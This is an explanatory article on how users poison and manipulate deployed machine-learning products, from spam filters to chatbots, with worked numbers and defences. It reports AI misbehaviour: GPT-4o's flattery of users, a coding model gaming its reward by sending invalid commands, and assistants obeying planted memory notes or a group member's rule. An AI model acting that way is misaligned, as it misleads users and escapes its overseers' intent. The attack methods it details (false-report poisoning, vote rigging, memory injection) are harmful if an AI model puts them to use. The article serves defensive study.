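# How users exploit deployed machine-learning products, and how to find the shortcuts they use

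## How a deployed machine-learning product works and where users can reach it

Machine-learning software, such as spam filters, translation tools and chatbots, derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. A *deployed product* is a trained model in public use, together with the software, memory and feedback channels around it. Its makers do not know most of the people who use it, and some of those people feed it input that makes it worse for everybody else. This problem is older than chatbots. According to the taxonomy of such attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers had fooled spam filters by 2004 and had corrupted one through its training data by 2008.

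### From collected messages to retraining

Suppose a company that runs a messaging service wants to keep spam out of inboxes. It collects 10,000 messages, and its staff read each one and mark it as spam or legitimate. Half are spam. Each mark is a *label*, the answer the model learns to predict for a training example. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) used a training set of the same size and mix when they attacked SpamBayes, a popular spam filter.

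Training sets the *weights*, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. A simple filter has one weight per word. Suppose the name of a small shop appears in 2 of the 5,000 spam messages and 18 of the 5,000 legitimate ones. The word's spam score is then 2 / (2 + 18) = 0.1, and the filter treats the name as a sign of honest mail. A whole message gets a score that combines the scores of its words, and two thresholds sort messages into legitimate, unsure and spam. A large language model has billions of weights with no such readable meaning, but much of machine learning fits one formula, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write as a search for the rule $f$ that minimises

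$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda J(f)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ is its label, $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, $J(f)$ is a penalty for complicated rules, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that second penalty. Anyone who gets an example into the training set adds a term to the sum.

Before release, the company tests the filter on messages it held back from training. The result predicts how well the filter will work only if future messages resemble the collected ones, and an attacker can send messages that don't. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, add that test accuracy is an average. A model can score almost perfectly and still be wrong about rare kinds of input, which someone can then send on purpose. It may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

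The company then serves the filter, which means running it on live messages. A small filter needs only one ordinary machine. Large language models need expensive processors, so customers share them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this sharing works. Each customer sharing the machines is called a *tenant*. The hardware processes requests from several tenants together in a *batch*, and a *KV cache* stores the model's intermediate results for text already processed, so the machine doesn't have to compute them again.

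Finally, the company collects feedback through a "report spam" or "not spam" button under every message. Each press supplies a new label, and once a week the company retrains the filter on the old and new messages.

Some products repeat this loop much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into reward signals, which are numbers used in training to make some outputs more likely than others. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user sessions, adjusts the weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it, all in about five hours. For its code-completion model, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and gather the data for the next training step. In a comparison on live users, the coding model's edits survived in the code 2.28%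 more often with this method, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that when a model keeps learning, an adversary has the chance to shape each change, and that such gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

Tests run between retraining and release can miss problems even when nobody is attacking the product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated test results looked good and users in the trial liked the model, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout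 finished. The company blames a combination of changes, so the ratings were at most part of the cause, but ratings from some users still helped to change the answers that all users got.

### Routes from one user to the others

Retraining is the most direct way for one person's input to affect another person's inbox. If a group of users reports a newspaper's mailings as spam, next week's filter will have been trained on those reports and will affect every subscriber.

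Users can change how a product behaves through its stored memory, without any retraining. Barreno and colleagues imagine a security system that blocks any computer from which an attack appears to come. An attacker can get an innocent computer blocked by forging traffic in its name. A message filter with a list of banned senders has the same weakness. In products that use a language model, memory includes saved notes, shared documents and retrieved web pages. Zhou and colleagues explain that the application joins all of these with the developer's instructions and the user's question into one sequence of tokens, and that current models don't enforce any boundary between them. The model can therefore treat a sentence that a stranger planted in a document as an instruction.

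Users who share computation can delay one another even when they have no content in common. A mail filter that inspects images takes far longer to process an image than plain text, so a flood of messages with images can delay everyone's mail. On a shared language-model service, one tenant's requests affect how long another tenant waits.

The remaining route is through the product's wrong decisions. An attacker who finds an existing mistake can exploit it without altering the product. Because a filter sits between senders and recipients, most of its mistakes harm someone other than the person who caused them, such as a recipient who gets a fraudulent message or a shop whose order confirmations never arrive.

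Few products leave all of these routes open. In the spring and early summer of 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders both send queries and see the outputs, and a quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to anything. Only 6.6% said that their training data was public, and 71.6% said that outsiders could not access it. These figures probably understate how many products let outsiders influence training, because a user who presses a report button changes the data set without having access to it. Grosse and colleagues raise a similar concern about data from the internet, since 10% of the practitioners with closed training data had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources.

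### Attacks on learning and attacks on a finished model

The standard way to sort these attacks comes from the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues. *Causative* attacks influence learning through the training data. *Exploratory* attacks leave the training alone and probe the finished model, or analyse it offline, for mistakes to use. Cutting across that is the kind of damage. An *integrity* attack gets hostile input past the system, while an *availability* attack produces so many errors that people can no longer use it. In 2010 the group worked the scheme out for a spam filter:

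| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless mail containing the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns to accept them | Send spam padded with everyday words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | Reword or disguise a spam message until it passes | Send spam in the victim's name, so that bounce notices and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |

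Each of these can be *targeted* at one message or person, or *indiscriminate*. Barreno and colleagues treat that as a sliding scale.

The meanings of "integrity attack" and "availability attack" have shifted a little since. The 2010 paper ties integrity to spam that gets through and availability to honest mail that gets blocked, so a filter that blocks one shop's mail and otherwise works perfectly has suffered an availability attack. Later definitions depend on how well the whole product still works. Grosse and colleagues define an availability attack as one that lowers overall performance until the system may be unusable, and an integrity attack as one that preserves performance while making specific outputs wrong. NIST counts any deliberate interference with other users' timely and reliable access as an availability attack, which includes slowing the product down as well as causing errors.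 Under these later definitions, blocking the one shop's mail is an integrity attack. This distinction is more useful because a company notices a broken filter within hours but may never notice that one sender's mail is missing.

The table's category for exploratory availability attacks also has more examples now. In 2010 such attacks on the learning part of a system were uncommon, and the authors suspected that anyone who wanted to shut a service down without touching its training had easier ways to do it. NIST now lists "energy-latency" attacks, in which an attacker who can only send queries makes a model slow or expensive to run. It also adds two goals that the 2006 scheme lacks, extracting private information (including the weights) and getting a model to produce what its owner forbids.

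### Six adversaries of a model service

Barreno's scheme sorts attacks by what they do, while Zhou and colleagues sort attackers by their position in a cloud-hosted language model service. They divide the service into five layers, from the supply of data and weights to the answer on the screen, and mark five trust boundaries, where parties with no reason to trust one another interact. They derive six classes of adversary from these layers and boundaries.

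| Adversary | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | The model's answers, sometimes with its word probabilities | Their own requests, and through them the computing time left for others |
| Customisation user | The behaviour of a model adapted to their data | That model, through the training examples they upload |
| Content injector | Often nothing directly | Web pages, documents, e-mails or tool responses that enter someone else's session |
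| Side-channel observer | Response times on shared machines, or the size of encrypted packets; no content | Nothing; the aim is to infer what other people wrote or received |
| Provider or intermediary | All prompts, outputs and settings on the provider's side | Which model really answers, and how much usage appears on the bill |
| Supply-chain attacker | The data, model files or loading code they control | The model itself, or the machine that loads it |

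The classes are not a ranking, and one person can belong to several.

Two of the routes described above fit the list awkwardly. A user who gives false ratings has the access of a query-only user but the effect of a supply-chain attacker, and Zhou and colleagues class the poisoning of human feedback as a supply-chain attack. The class for attackers who share a machine with other tenants covers only eavesdropping, although such an attacker may also be able to slow other people's requests or disturb their answers. There is also little research in these areas. Of the 120 studies that the paper codes, 65 deal with query-only users and 5 with availability and cost, and none of the 50 defences among them protects availability or cost. The paper may not include every relevant study, but its search was especially careful for work on availability and side channels and only sampled the far larger literature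 on getting models to misbehave, so the true imbalance is likely to be greater.

### Stating a threat model

A defender cannot guard every boundary against everyone, so a *threat model* specifies which attacker the defence is meant to stop. It describes that attacker's goals, access, knowledge and costs. NIST distinguishes control over the training data, its labels, the model, the inputs at the time of use and the source code, as well as the ability to send queries. Knowledge ranges from *white-box*, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through *grey-box* to *black-box*, where they know next to nothing and can at most send queries. Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders both weigh costs against benefits. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, brings in $B$ and costs $C$, it is worth trying when $pB > C$. A defence is worth buying when it costs less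 than the losses it can be expected to prevent.

Researchers disagree about how capable an attacker to assume. Barreno and colleagues follow the custom in computer security and would rather overestimate the attacker. Grosse and colleagues think that research has gone too far in this direction. Of 16 papers on poisoning (changing what a model learns by adding or altering its training data), 13 let the attacker alter 10 to 30% of the data, a range that few practitioners reported. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A defender should assume that the attacker knows how the filter works, because this knowledge leaks and nobody can take it back. The defender need not make the same assumption about access, which the defender grants and can count.

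Suppose a merchant wants the message filter to send a rival shop's order confirmations to spam folders. The merchant can send messages and press the report button from ordinary accounts, but cannot access the stored data, the weights or the code. Buying something from the rival gets the merchant a real confirmation, which contains most of the words to imitate. The merchant does not need to falsify labels, because messages that mix the rival's vocabulary with an obvious scam are spam, and honest staff will label them as spam.

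The attack needs few messages. About 100 such messages would make up 1% of the training set. If each contains the rival's name, that word now appears in 102 of 5,100 spam messages and still in 18 of 5,000 legitimate ones, and its score, adjusted for the unequal totals, rises from 0.1 to about 0.85. If each also contains a common word such as "invoice", previously found in 50 spam and 450 legitimate messages, that word's score rises only from 0.1 to about 0.25. The attack therefore shifts the scores of rare words most, and those are the words that distinguish one sender from others. Measurements on SpamBayes support this. With 1% of a training set of about 1,000 messages under the attacker's control, and half of the target message's words guessed correctly, Barreno and colleagues found that the filter classified the target as legitimate in only 5.8% of cases, as spam in 23%, and as unsure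 in the rest. With every word guessed, it classified 86% as spam.

Writing down the goal also affects which defence to choose. The same paper tests a check that trains small trial filters with and without each new message and rejects the message if accuracy drops. The check caught every message in the indiscriminate attacks, which were stuffed with dictionary words to make the filter block mail in general. It caught only 7% to 25% of messages in targeted attacks, probably because the one message under attack resembled nothing in the set used to measure accuracy. It also made training roughly a hundred times slower. Against the merchant, a cap on how many messages from one sender can enter each round of training seems the better choice. With a cap of one, the attack needs about 100 accounts instead of one. If accounts are free, that gives the company very little protection, and it would have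 to make new accounts expensive or keep their messages out of training until they have some history.

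## False feedback from users who help train the product

When a company retrains its product on users' reactions, those users do some of the labelling that staff did before release. Most answer honestly, but the company has trouble finding those who don't, because true and false reports come through the same button and look the same in the data.

### How reactions become training data

The simplest form of user feedback is a spam report, which supplies a label that counts as much as one from staff when the model is next retrained. When someone gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, the system stores the prompt, the answer and the vote, and training makes the model more likely to produce well-rated answers. OpenAI combines these votes with other reward signals, including ones for correctness and safety, and the relative weight of the signals affects how the finished model behaves.

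Conversations can become training data even if users never press a rating button. A company can train a model to imitate what people write to it, or infer a rating from the user's next message, counting thanks as approval and complaints as disapproval. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined inferred ratings in public collections of chats and found them noisy. Users tended to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused, and some of the praise came from people who were coaxing it into harmful tasks. Training on that praise would reward answers the company wants to prevent.

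Fewer than a hundred false reports can be enough to make a spam filter block legitimate messages. Suppose the messaging company trains a separate filter for one small firm. The word "invoice" occurs in 25 of the training messages, and 5 of those (20%) are spam. An attacker sends 75 messages containing the word to their own accounts and reports them all as spam. After retraining, the word occurs in 100 messages, of which 80 are spam. If 80% is enough for the filter to block a message, it now blocks the firm's legitimate invoices.

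More generally, if a word occurs in $n$ training messages and $s$ of them are spam, the number of extra spam messages needed to raise its spam share to $t$ is

$$k = \frac{tn - s}{1 - t}$$

With $n = 25$, $s = 5$ and $t = 0.8$, this gives 75. In the large shared filter described earlier, "invoice" occurred in 500 messages, 50 of them spam, and reaching the same $t$ would take 1,750. The formula leaves out the adjustment for unequal totals. It also doesn't include the number of users, because an attacker has to outweigh only the examples that contain the same word. A few accounts can therefore change how a filter shared by millions of people treats a word, if few of those people use it.

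### Attacks on spam filters

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured this on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that the attacker can write the body of an e-mail but not its headers, and that all the attacker's messages enter the training set as spam. As with the merchant's messages, the labels are correct, and the harm comes from words in the spam that also appear in legitimate mail.

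Their broad attack filled each message with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The researchers added 101 such messages to 10,000 ordinary ones, half of them spam, which gave the attacker control of 1% of the training set. The filter then misclassified 36% of honest mail. A user who has to retrieve every third honest message from another folder will probably switch the filter off, which lets all the spam through. This version of the attack is easy to notice, though. When the attacker's mail made up 2% of the messages, it contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined, so even a crude limit on message length would have hindered it.

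The group also tried to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the target's words correctly and used 300 attack messages against 5,000 ordinary ones, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets, though there were only 20. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time, a much weaker effect than the group reported in 2010 for a smaller training set. An attacker could not have predicted which of these results to expect.

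Spammers have tried something similar on Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that Google's anti-abuse team saw some of the most advanced spam groups report huge quantities of spam as "not spam" to teach Gmail's filter to let it through. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figure for how much the filter changed, so this is stronger evidence that professional spammers thought the method worth their time than that it worked.

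Attackers can also aim false reports at honest people. Bursztein mentions a group from the forum 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the CNN app's rating in the app stores, and a black-market post on how to use Google against a competitor. Such attacks work if the product penalises whatever people complain about, and the attacker doesn't need to get anything past a filter.

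### Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the most famous case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is harder to interpret than its reputation suggests. Microsoft launched Tay in March 2016, and anyone could talk to it on Twitter and two messaging apps. In less than a day it was posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after launch, according to VentureBeat.

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of poisoning, and it did pick up new language from the people who talked to it. But Tay also repeated what users told it to repeat (CNN, 2016), which requires no learning, only a feature that Microsoft should have removed before launch. Microsoft described a "coordinated attack", which fits either explanation, and we can't tell from the offensive posts alone how many came from each.

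Laboratory work gives cleaner evidence that users can change a model's behavior through the data it learns from. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers held toxic conversations with a chatbot that was later updated on its own dialogues. The updated chatbot gave toxic replies, and the researchers could control how many.

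### One user's votes on a language model

A user who can only rate a chatbot's answers, not write them, can still reward a falsehood that the model would not otherwise produce. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the answer when the model gives the false one. The random choice makes the false statement appear some of the time, so the attacker has something to upvote. If the model always gave the false statement, it would have little left to learn from the upvotes.

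In the main experiments the researchers trained on the votes with a method called KTO, which needs only single upvotes and downvotes. Training minimises the average, over all the stored votes, of

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\,\beta\,(r - z_0)\big), \qquad r = \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $f$ is $+1$ for an upvote and $-1$ for a downvote. The term $r$ compares the answer's probability under the model in training, $p_{\text{new}}$, with its probability under the original model, $p_{\text{old}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how steeply the penalty reacts, and $z_0$ is a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall. An upvote therefore makes the answer more probable, and a downvote makes it less probable. The formula has no term for who voted, so two hundred votes from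 one person count as much as one vote each from two hundred people.

The standard training set had 200 hostile ratings and 1,800 ordinary ones from a public collection. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and ran cross-checks on another model of the same size. They then asked the trained model plain questions without the instruction to choose at random.

One set of hostile votes promoted a false claim about an animal that doesn't exist. Given a choice between a true and a false statement, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterward, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the test question. Because 51% is about what random guessing would produce, the votes had done more to remove the model's preference for the true statement than to create one for the false statement. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.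 The model's rate of choosing insecure code, which skips a security check on the server it connects to, rose to 53%.

Hostile ratings had much less effect on open-ended questions, except for code. When the model had to write its own program, it produced the insecure version in 60% of cases. When it had to say in its own words what the animal was or what the markets were doing, it returned to its original answers in every mix of up to 5,000 ratings that the researchers tried, even when 40% of the ratings were hostile. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily shift a model between two habits it already has than teach it something that contradicts what it has already learned. These results suggest that coding assistants are more vulnerable to false feedback than products that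 answer factual questions.

Ordinary ratings did little to offset the hostile ones. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers' explanation is similar to the one for the word "invoice": hostile ratings all shift the model in the same direction on one subject, and there is no reason for ratings on other subjects to offset them. The researchers tested at most 10,000 ordinary ratings, however, and a popular chatbot collects far more.

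The attack's effect also depends on how the company trains the model. With DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the measured effect was only about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls this comparable to the KTO results, which somewhat overstates the DPO effect.

The researchers trained the model on hostile ratings they had assembled themselves, and nobody voted through a live product. They also assumed a company that trains on raw votes, keeps the attacker's strange prompts in the data, and doesn't limit one person's share of the feedback. A large commercial model would probably follow the instruction to choose at random, since GPT-5 produced the false statement in about 43% of trials, but nobody retrained GPT-5 on the result. The study shows that votes alone can introduce false content into a model, but it is still unknown whether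 one person could do this to a leading chatbot today.

### Honest ratings with a harmful effect

User ratings can make a model worse even when no one is attacking it, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Users' votes sometimes favour the more agreeable answer and probably amplified the shift towards flattery. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who has just been flattered may well press thumbs-up, and may regret the advice a month later, when the product no longer collects feedback on it.

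OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in training the model and as one of the measures in its pre-release trial with users, so users' taste for flattery could both shape the model and help it pass the trial. OpenAI had no separate test for sycophancy, but has since added one and now treats personality faults as grounds for stopping a launch.

The episode gives no idea how *few* votes it takes to change a product's tone, because the bias was spread over ordinary users.

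### False signals that act at once

Some products respond to user data without retraining, so false input takes effect right away. A navigation app, for example, estimates traffic from the phones on a road and redirects drivers within minutes. In early 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart carrying 99 phones being pulled slowly through the streets of Berlin. Google Maps changed those streets from green to red, the color it uses for heavy traffic.

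Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports details that Weckert later supplied. Each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. The jam appeared only while the cart was moving. The street also had to be empty. If a single vehicle passed at normal speed, Maps showed normal traffic again, presumably because a real jam would have held that vehicle up too. In a later interview, Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert said that each phone had its own Google account and that collecting the phones had taken more than a year of planning. Others reportedly produced the same effect with as few as 20 phones.

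Attackers can do the same with software instead of the cart. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) created many fake drivers on the navigation app Waze, built up their reputations, and sent false positions that simulated heavy traffic. Waze changed the routes it recommended to real drivers. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) found that scripts could also report fake accidents and police activity and outweigh the reports of real users. The scripts looked like phones to the Waze server, so counting devices does not protect against this attack.

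Public rankings of AI models have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker can tell which model wrote an answer with over 95% accuracy, and so can reliably vote for a favourite. In a simulation on past votes, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, but the attacker had to go through some 45,000 comparisons to cast them because the favourite appeared in only a few. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) showed that an attacker can waste fewer comparisons by also voting in those between other models. It improved rankings by adding hundreds of new votes to a record of 1.7 million. Both studies were done offline, and Chatbot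 Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempts.

A false label can stay in a training set for years, much longer than a false traffic jam, which disappears soon after the cart leaves. But the false jam does its damage sooner, and no test between collection and release can stop it.

### Defences

#### Limits on each account

As an alternative to the per-account cap described earlier, Bursztein suggests giving a user's reports less weight as they file more. Suppose an account's second report counts half as much as its first, the third one-third as much, and so on. Seventy-five reports from one account then count as about 4.9 full-weight reports, and the spam share of "invoice" rises from 20% to 33% instead of 80%. To reach 80%, the attacker would need 75 accounts that file one report each, or about 15 that file 75 each.

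Under such a rule, the voting attack by Hillel and colleagues, which one person could carry out, would require dozens of accounts. The rule wouldn't stop someone who has the accounts, and Bursztein notes that such limits are a major reason a black market in accounts exists. Chatbot Arena therefore uses logins, bot detection, rate limits and CAPTCHAs to make each account harder to obtain and each vote harder to cast. In the ranking attack, these measures also slow down the tens of thousands of comparisons from which the attacker learns nothing useful.

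Punishing whoever seems to benefit from false feedback is a mistake. Bursztein's team often saw attackers give fake approval to legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get an innocent person penalised.

#### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

A company can also use the small trial filters described earlier to test whether a new example does harm. When Nelson and colleagues tried this in 2008 with 50 test messages, each message from the broad attack reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and each ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two. The check failed against the attack aimed at a single future message, because nothing in the test set resembled the target.

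Tests of the whole model have the same blind spot. Bursztein advises companies to run the new version beside the old one on the same traffic, and to keep a curated "golden" set of examples that every version must get right. If 3 of 1,000 golden messages are invoices, a filter that blocks all invoices loses only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, which could be mistaken for random variation. In the voting experiments, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed while the model picked up false news. Reporting results separately for each kind of message or question would make errors on all three invoices stand out, but only if someone had thought to make invoices a category.

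Discarding examples can also create a new shortcut. Jackson and colleagues at first threw away cases in which Cursor's coding model sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Because those attempts could never earn a bad reward, the model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those cases as failures.

#### Robust averaging

Another approach is to combine ratings so that no single person can change the result much. If nine people rate an answer 4 out of 10 and a tenth gives it a 10, the mean rises to 4.6, but the median stays at 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging, such as choosing the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

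The more elaborate methods do not necessarily have this property. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that raters can gain by misreporting under two existing methods designed for people who disagree. In the worst case for one method, a single dishonest rater can make the result arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody. The example is constructed, so it gives little indication of how often this would happen.

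A more basic problem for chatbots is that a median needs several opinions of the same thing, and a chatbot's answer usually gets at most one vote, from the person who asked. The company can pool votes by subject, but if only the attacker asks about an imaginary animal, the attacker's opinion is the median. Robust averaging therefore best protects popular subjects, which were already the hardest to corrupt.

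#### Delay and rollback

A company that delays retraining has time to find fake accounts before their reports affect the model, provided it looks for them. For some products, waiting has drawbacks. Jackson and colleagues refresh Cursor's model every few hours, partly because they want to train on reactions to the current version. Reactions to an older version make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

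If a company releases a bad version, it can return to the previous one. By the Sunday after the GPT-4o rollout, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. This worked because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the product. A shop whose invoices go missing may take weeks to find out, and by then the filter has been retrained several more times.

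Restoring old weights also leaves the false feedback in storage, so the next retraining will use it again. To remove it, the company needs a record of which account supplied each example and which model versions were trained on it.

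## Planted content in assistants' memory and shared documents

Restoring a model's old weights also does not change the product's stored memory. Many assistants save notes about their users and use them in later conversations, so a false note can outlast the conversation that produced it.

### How a stored note changes a later answer

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant to summarise a web article about invoicing. The page contains an instruction for any assistant to remember that the reader prefers a certain invoicing program. The assistant writes the summary and also saves the preference. A month later the bookkeeper asks which program to buy, and the assistant finds the saved preference and recommends that program.

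Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the two sessions as

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M), \qquad y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

$M$ is the memory before the first session, and $U$ is what the user submits, including any attached document. The writing step $W$ selects what to save. In the later session, the retrieval step $R$ selects notes that seem relevant to the new request $U'$, and the language model $G$ produces the answer $y$ from the request and those notes. The document is no longer part of the input, and the note saved from it looks like something the user once said.

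Products carry out these steps differently. In some, the model itself decides what to save, while in others a separate program reads the conversation and extracts notes from it. For retrieval, a product may search for notes that resemble the request, have another model choose them, or simply show the model every note each time. A planted note has to get through writing and retrieval, and then the model has to act on it, so the chance of success is

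$$p = p_{\text{write}} \times p_{\text{retrieve}} \times p_{\text{act}}$$

where each factor assumes that the previous step succeeded. Studies that quote only the last factor make an attack look more reliable than it is.

### Outsiders who plant notes

Companies already try to promote themselves by planting instructions in assistants' memory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding over 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in 14 industries, in 60 days of AI-related links in e-mail traffic. Typically, a company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Companies can generate these buttons with free tools. All the companies Microsoft found were real businesses, including health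 and finance sites and one security vendor.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants saved the notes or how often their recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. As with the spammers' false reports to Gmail, the attempts alone don't show that the method works.

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed. They paired 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories, and hid in each document a reusable attack text that they had tuned beforehand. When the model managed its own memory, it saved between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false memories about a user's preferences or beliefs. For memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends files, the rate ranged from 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97% (GPT-5.4). All six models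 resisted the attack better when a separate program managed the memory.

The researchers then opened new conversations without the document. Retrieval found the false memory at least 90% of the time when the new topic was related to it, and at most 18% of the time when it wasn't. Agents that retrieved a related memory acted on it in 60 to 89% of cases. The paper's abstract reports this figure, which leaves out the first two steps. Multiplying the rates for all three steps gives about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69% for GPT-5.5. The paper's own end-to-end estimates for related requests range from 3% to 66% for agents' actions and from 41% to 73.9% for conversation.

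The attacks also worked on live products. Of 25 attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, 24 planted a false memory in ChatGPT, 24 in Claude and 22 in Kimi. Because the researchers started from successful attacks, these counts are weak evidence of how often a new attack would work.

Some kinds of content are easier to plant than others. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 486 test cases in shopping, travel and finance on five models, and 41.9% of the attacks succeeded from start to finish. Planting false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, changing an agent's actions 35.5%, and changing its preferences only 6.8%. The agents usually kept their existing criteria for making a choice, which probably explains why planted preferences succeeded so much less often here than in *Hidden in Memory*. If so, a company gains more from a note that calls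 it an authority than from one that tells the assistant to recommend it first.

#### How long a planted note lasts

Most of these tests check one later conversation, but a real agent keeps working and adding to its memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) followed agents through 155 sequences of tasks. It planted a text once, in something the agent read during one task, and compared five open-source memory systems, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent.

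When all the tasks came from one kind of work, four of the five memory systems stored some form of the planted text in nearly every run, and the fifth, Mem0, did so in 61% of runs. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in 8 to 21% of later tasks. After the researchers tuned the text to each memory system, that rose to 9 to 46%, and 30 to 71% of runs contained at least one successful attack.

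Planted text worked less often when the agent's memory also held many harmless notes. In sequences that mixed several kinds of work, the researchers first gave the agent about 50 ordinary conversations to remember. The success rate fell for every system, to at most 5.3% of later tasks, and to zero for one called Letta. Tests that start with an empty memory therefore probably overstate the danger to a long-standing user on any one task. But the risk adds up over many tasks. In the system with the 5.3% rate, 45% of runs still contained at least one success.

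#### From one private assistant to the next

Planted text can also spread between assistants that share no memory. One assistant may save the text and copy it into a report, and a colleague's assistant may then save it from the report. In the larger simulated workplaces of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), one planted document infected 60 to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hand-offs.

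In the main version of this attack, each assistant also sent its new documents to the attacker's server, which put back a clean copy of the planted text. Without the server, the text degraded at every hand-off because assistants summarise and paraphrase what they read. An employer can block the main version by not letting assistants contact unknown servers.

### One member of a group against the others

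Some assistants serve everyone in a group chat. An attacker in the group can announce a rule, for example that every reminder should include a certain link, without having to hide anything in a document. The assistant may then apply the rule to everyone's reminders. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, attribute the problem to training, which teaches models to distinguish the developer's instructions from a user's messages, but not one user from another.

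The researchers built 495 combinations of a group task and an attacker's goal, set in an airline's customer service, an office and a Slack workspace. The attack succeeded in 18.8% of cases with GPT-4.1-nano, 51% with GPT-4.1-mini, 69.4% with GPT-4.1 and 84.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the more capable models were easier to exploit. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. In the office and Slack settings, the same models followed instructions hidden in documents and other retrieved material in less than 4% of cases, so their resistance to instructions from strangers did not extend to instructions from a colleague.

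The rule often lasted beyond the conversation in which the attacker stated it. When five groups used the assistant at once, most of the successful attacks affected at least four of their tasks. Patlan and colleagues also tested two real products, using only accounts they controlled. After the researchers bypassed its safeguards, Continua, a group-chat assistant, put the attacker's link into another user's reminder. ElizaOS, which can handle cryptocurrency, transferred some to another user's account.

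### Contamination without an attacker

A shared memory can cause the same kind of damage even when everyone is honest. Suppose a hospital analyst asks an assistant to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant correctly answers 2 and saves the exchange. A colleague then asks for last year's count, meaning the previous calendar year, and also gets 2, although the right answer is 0.

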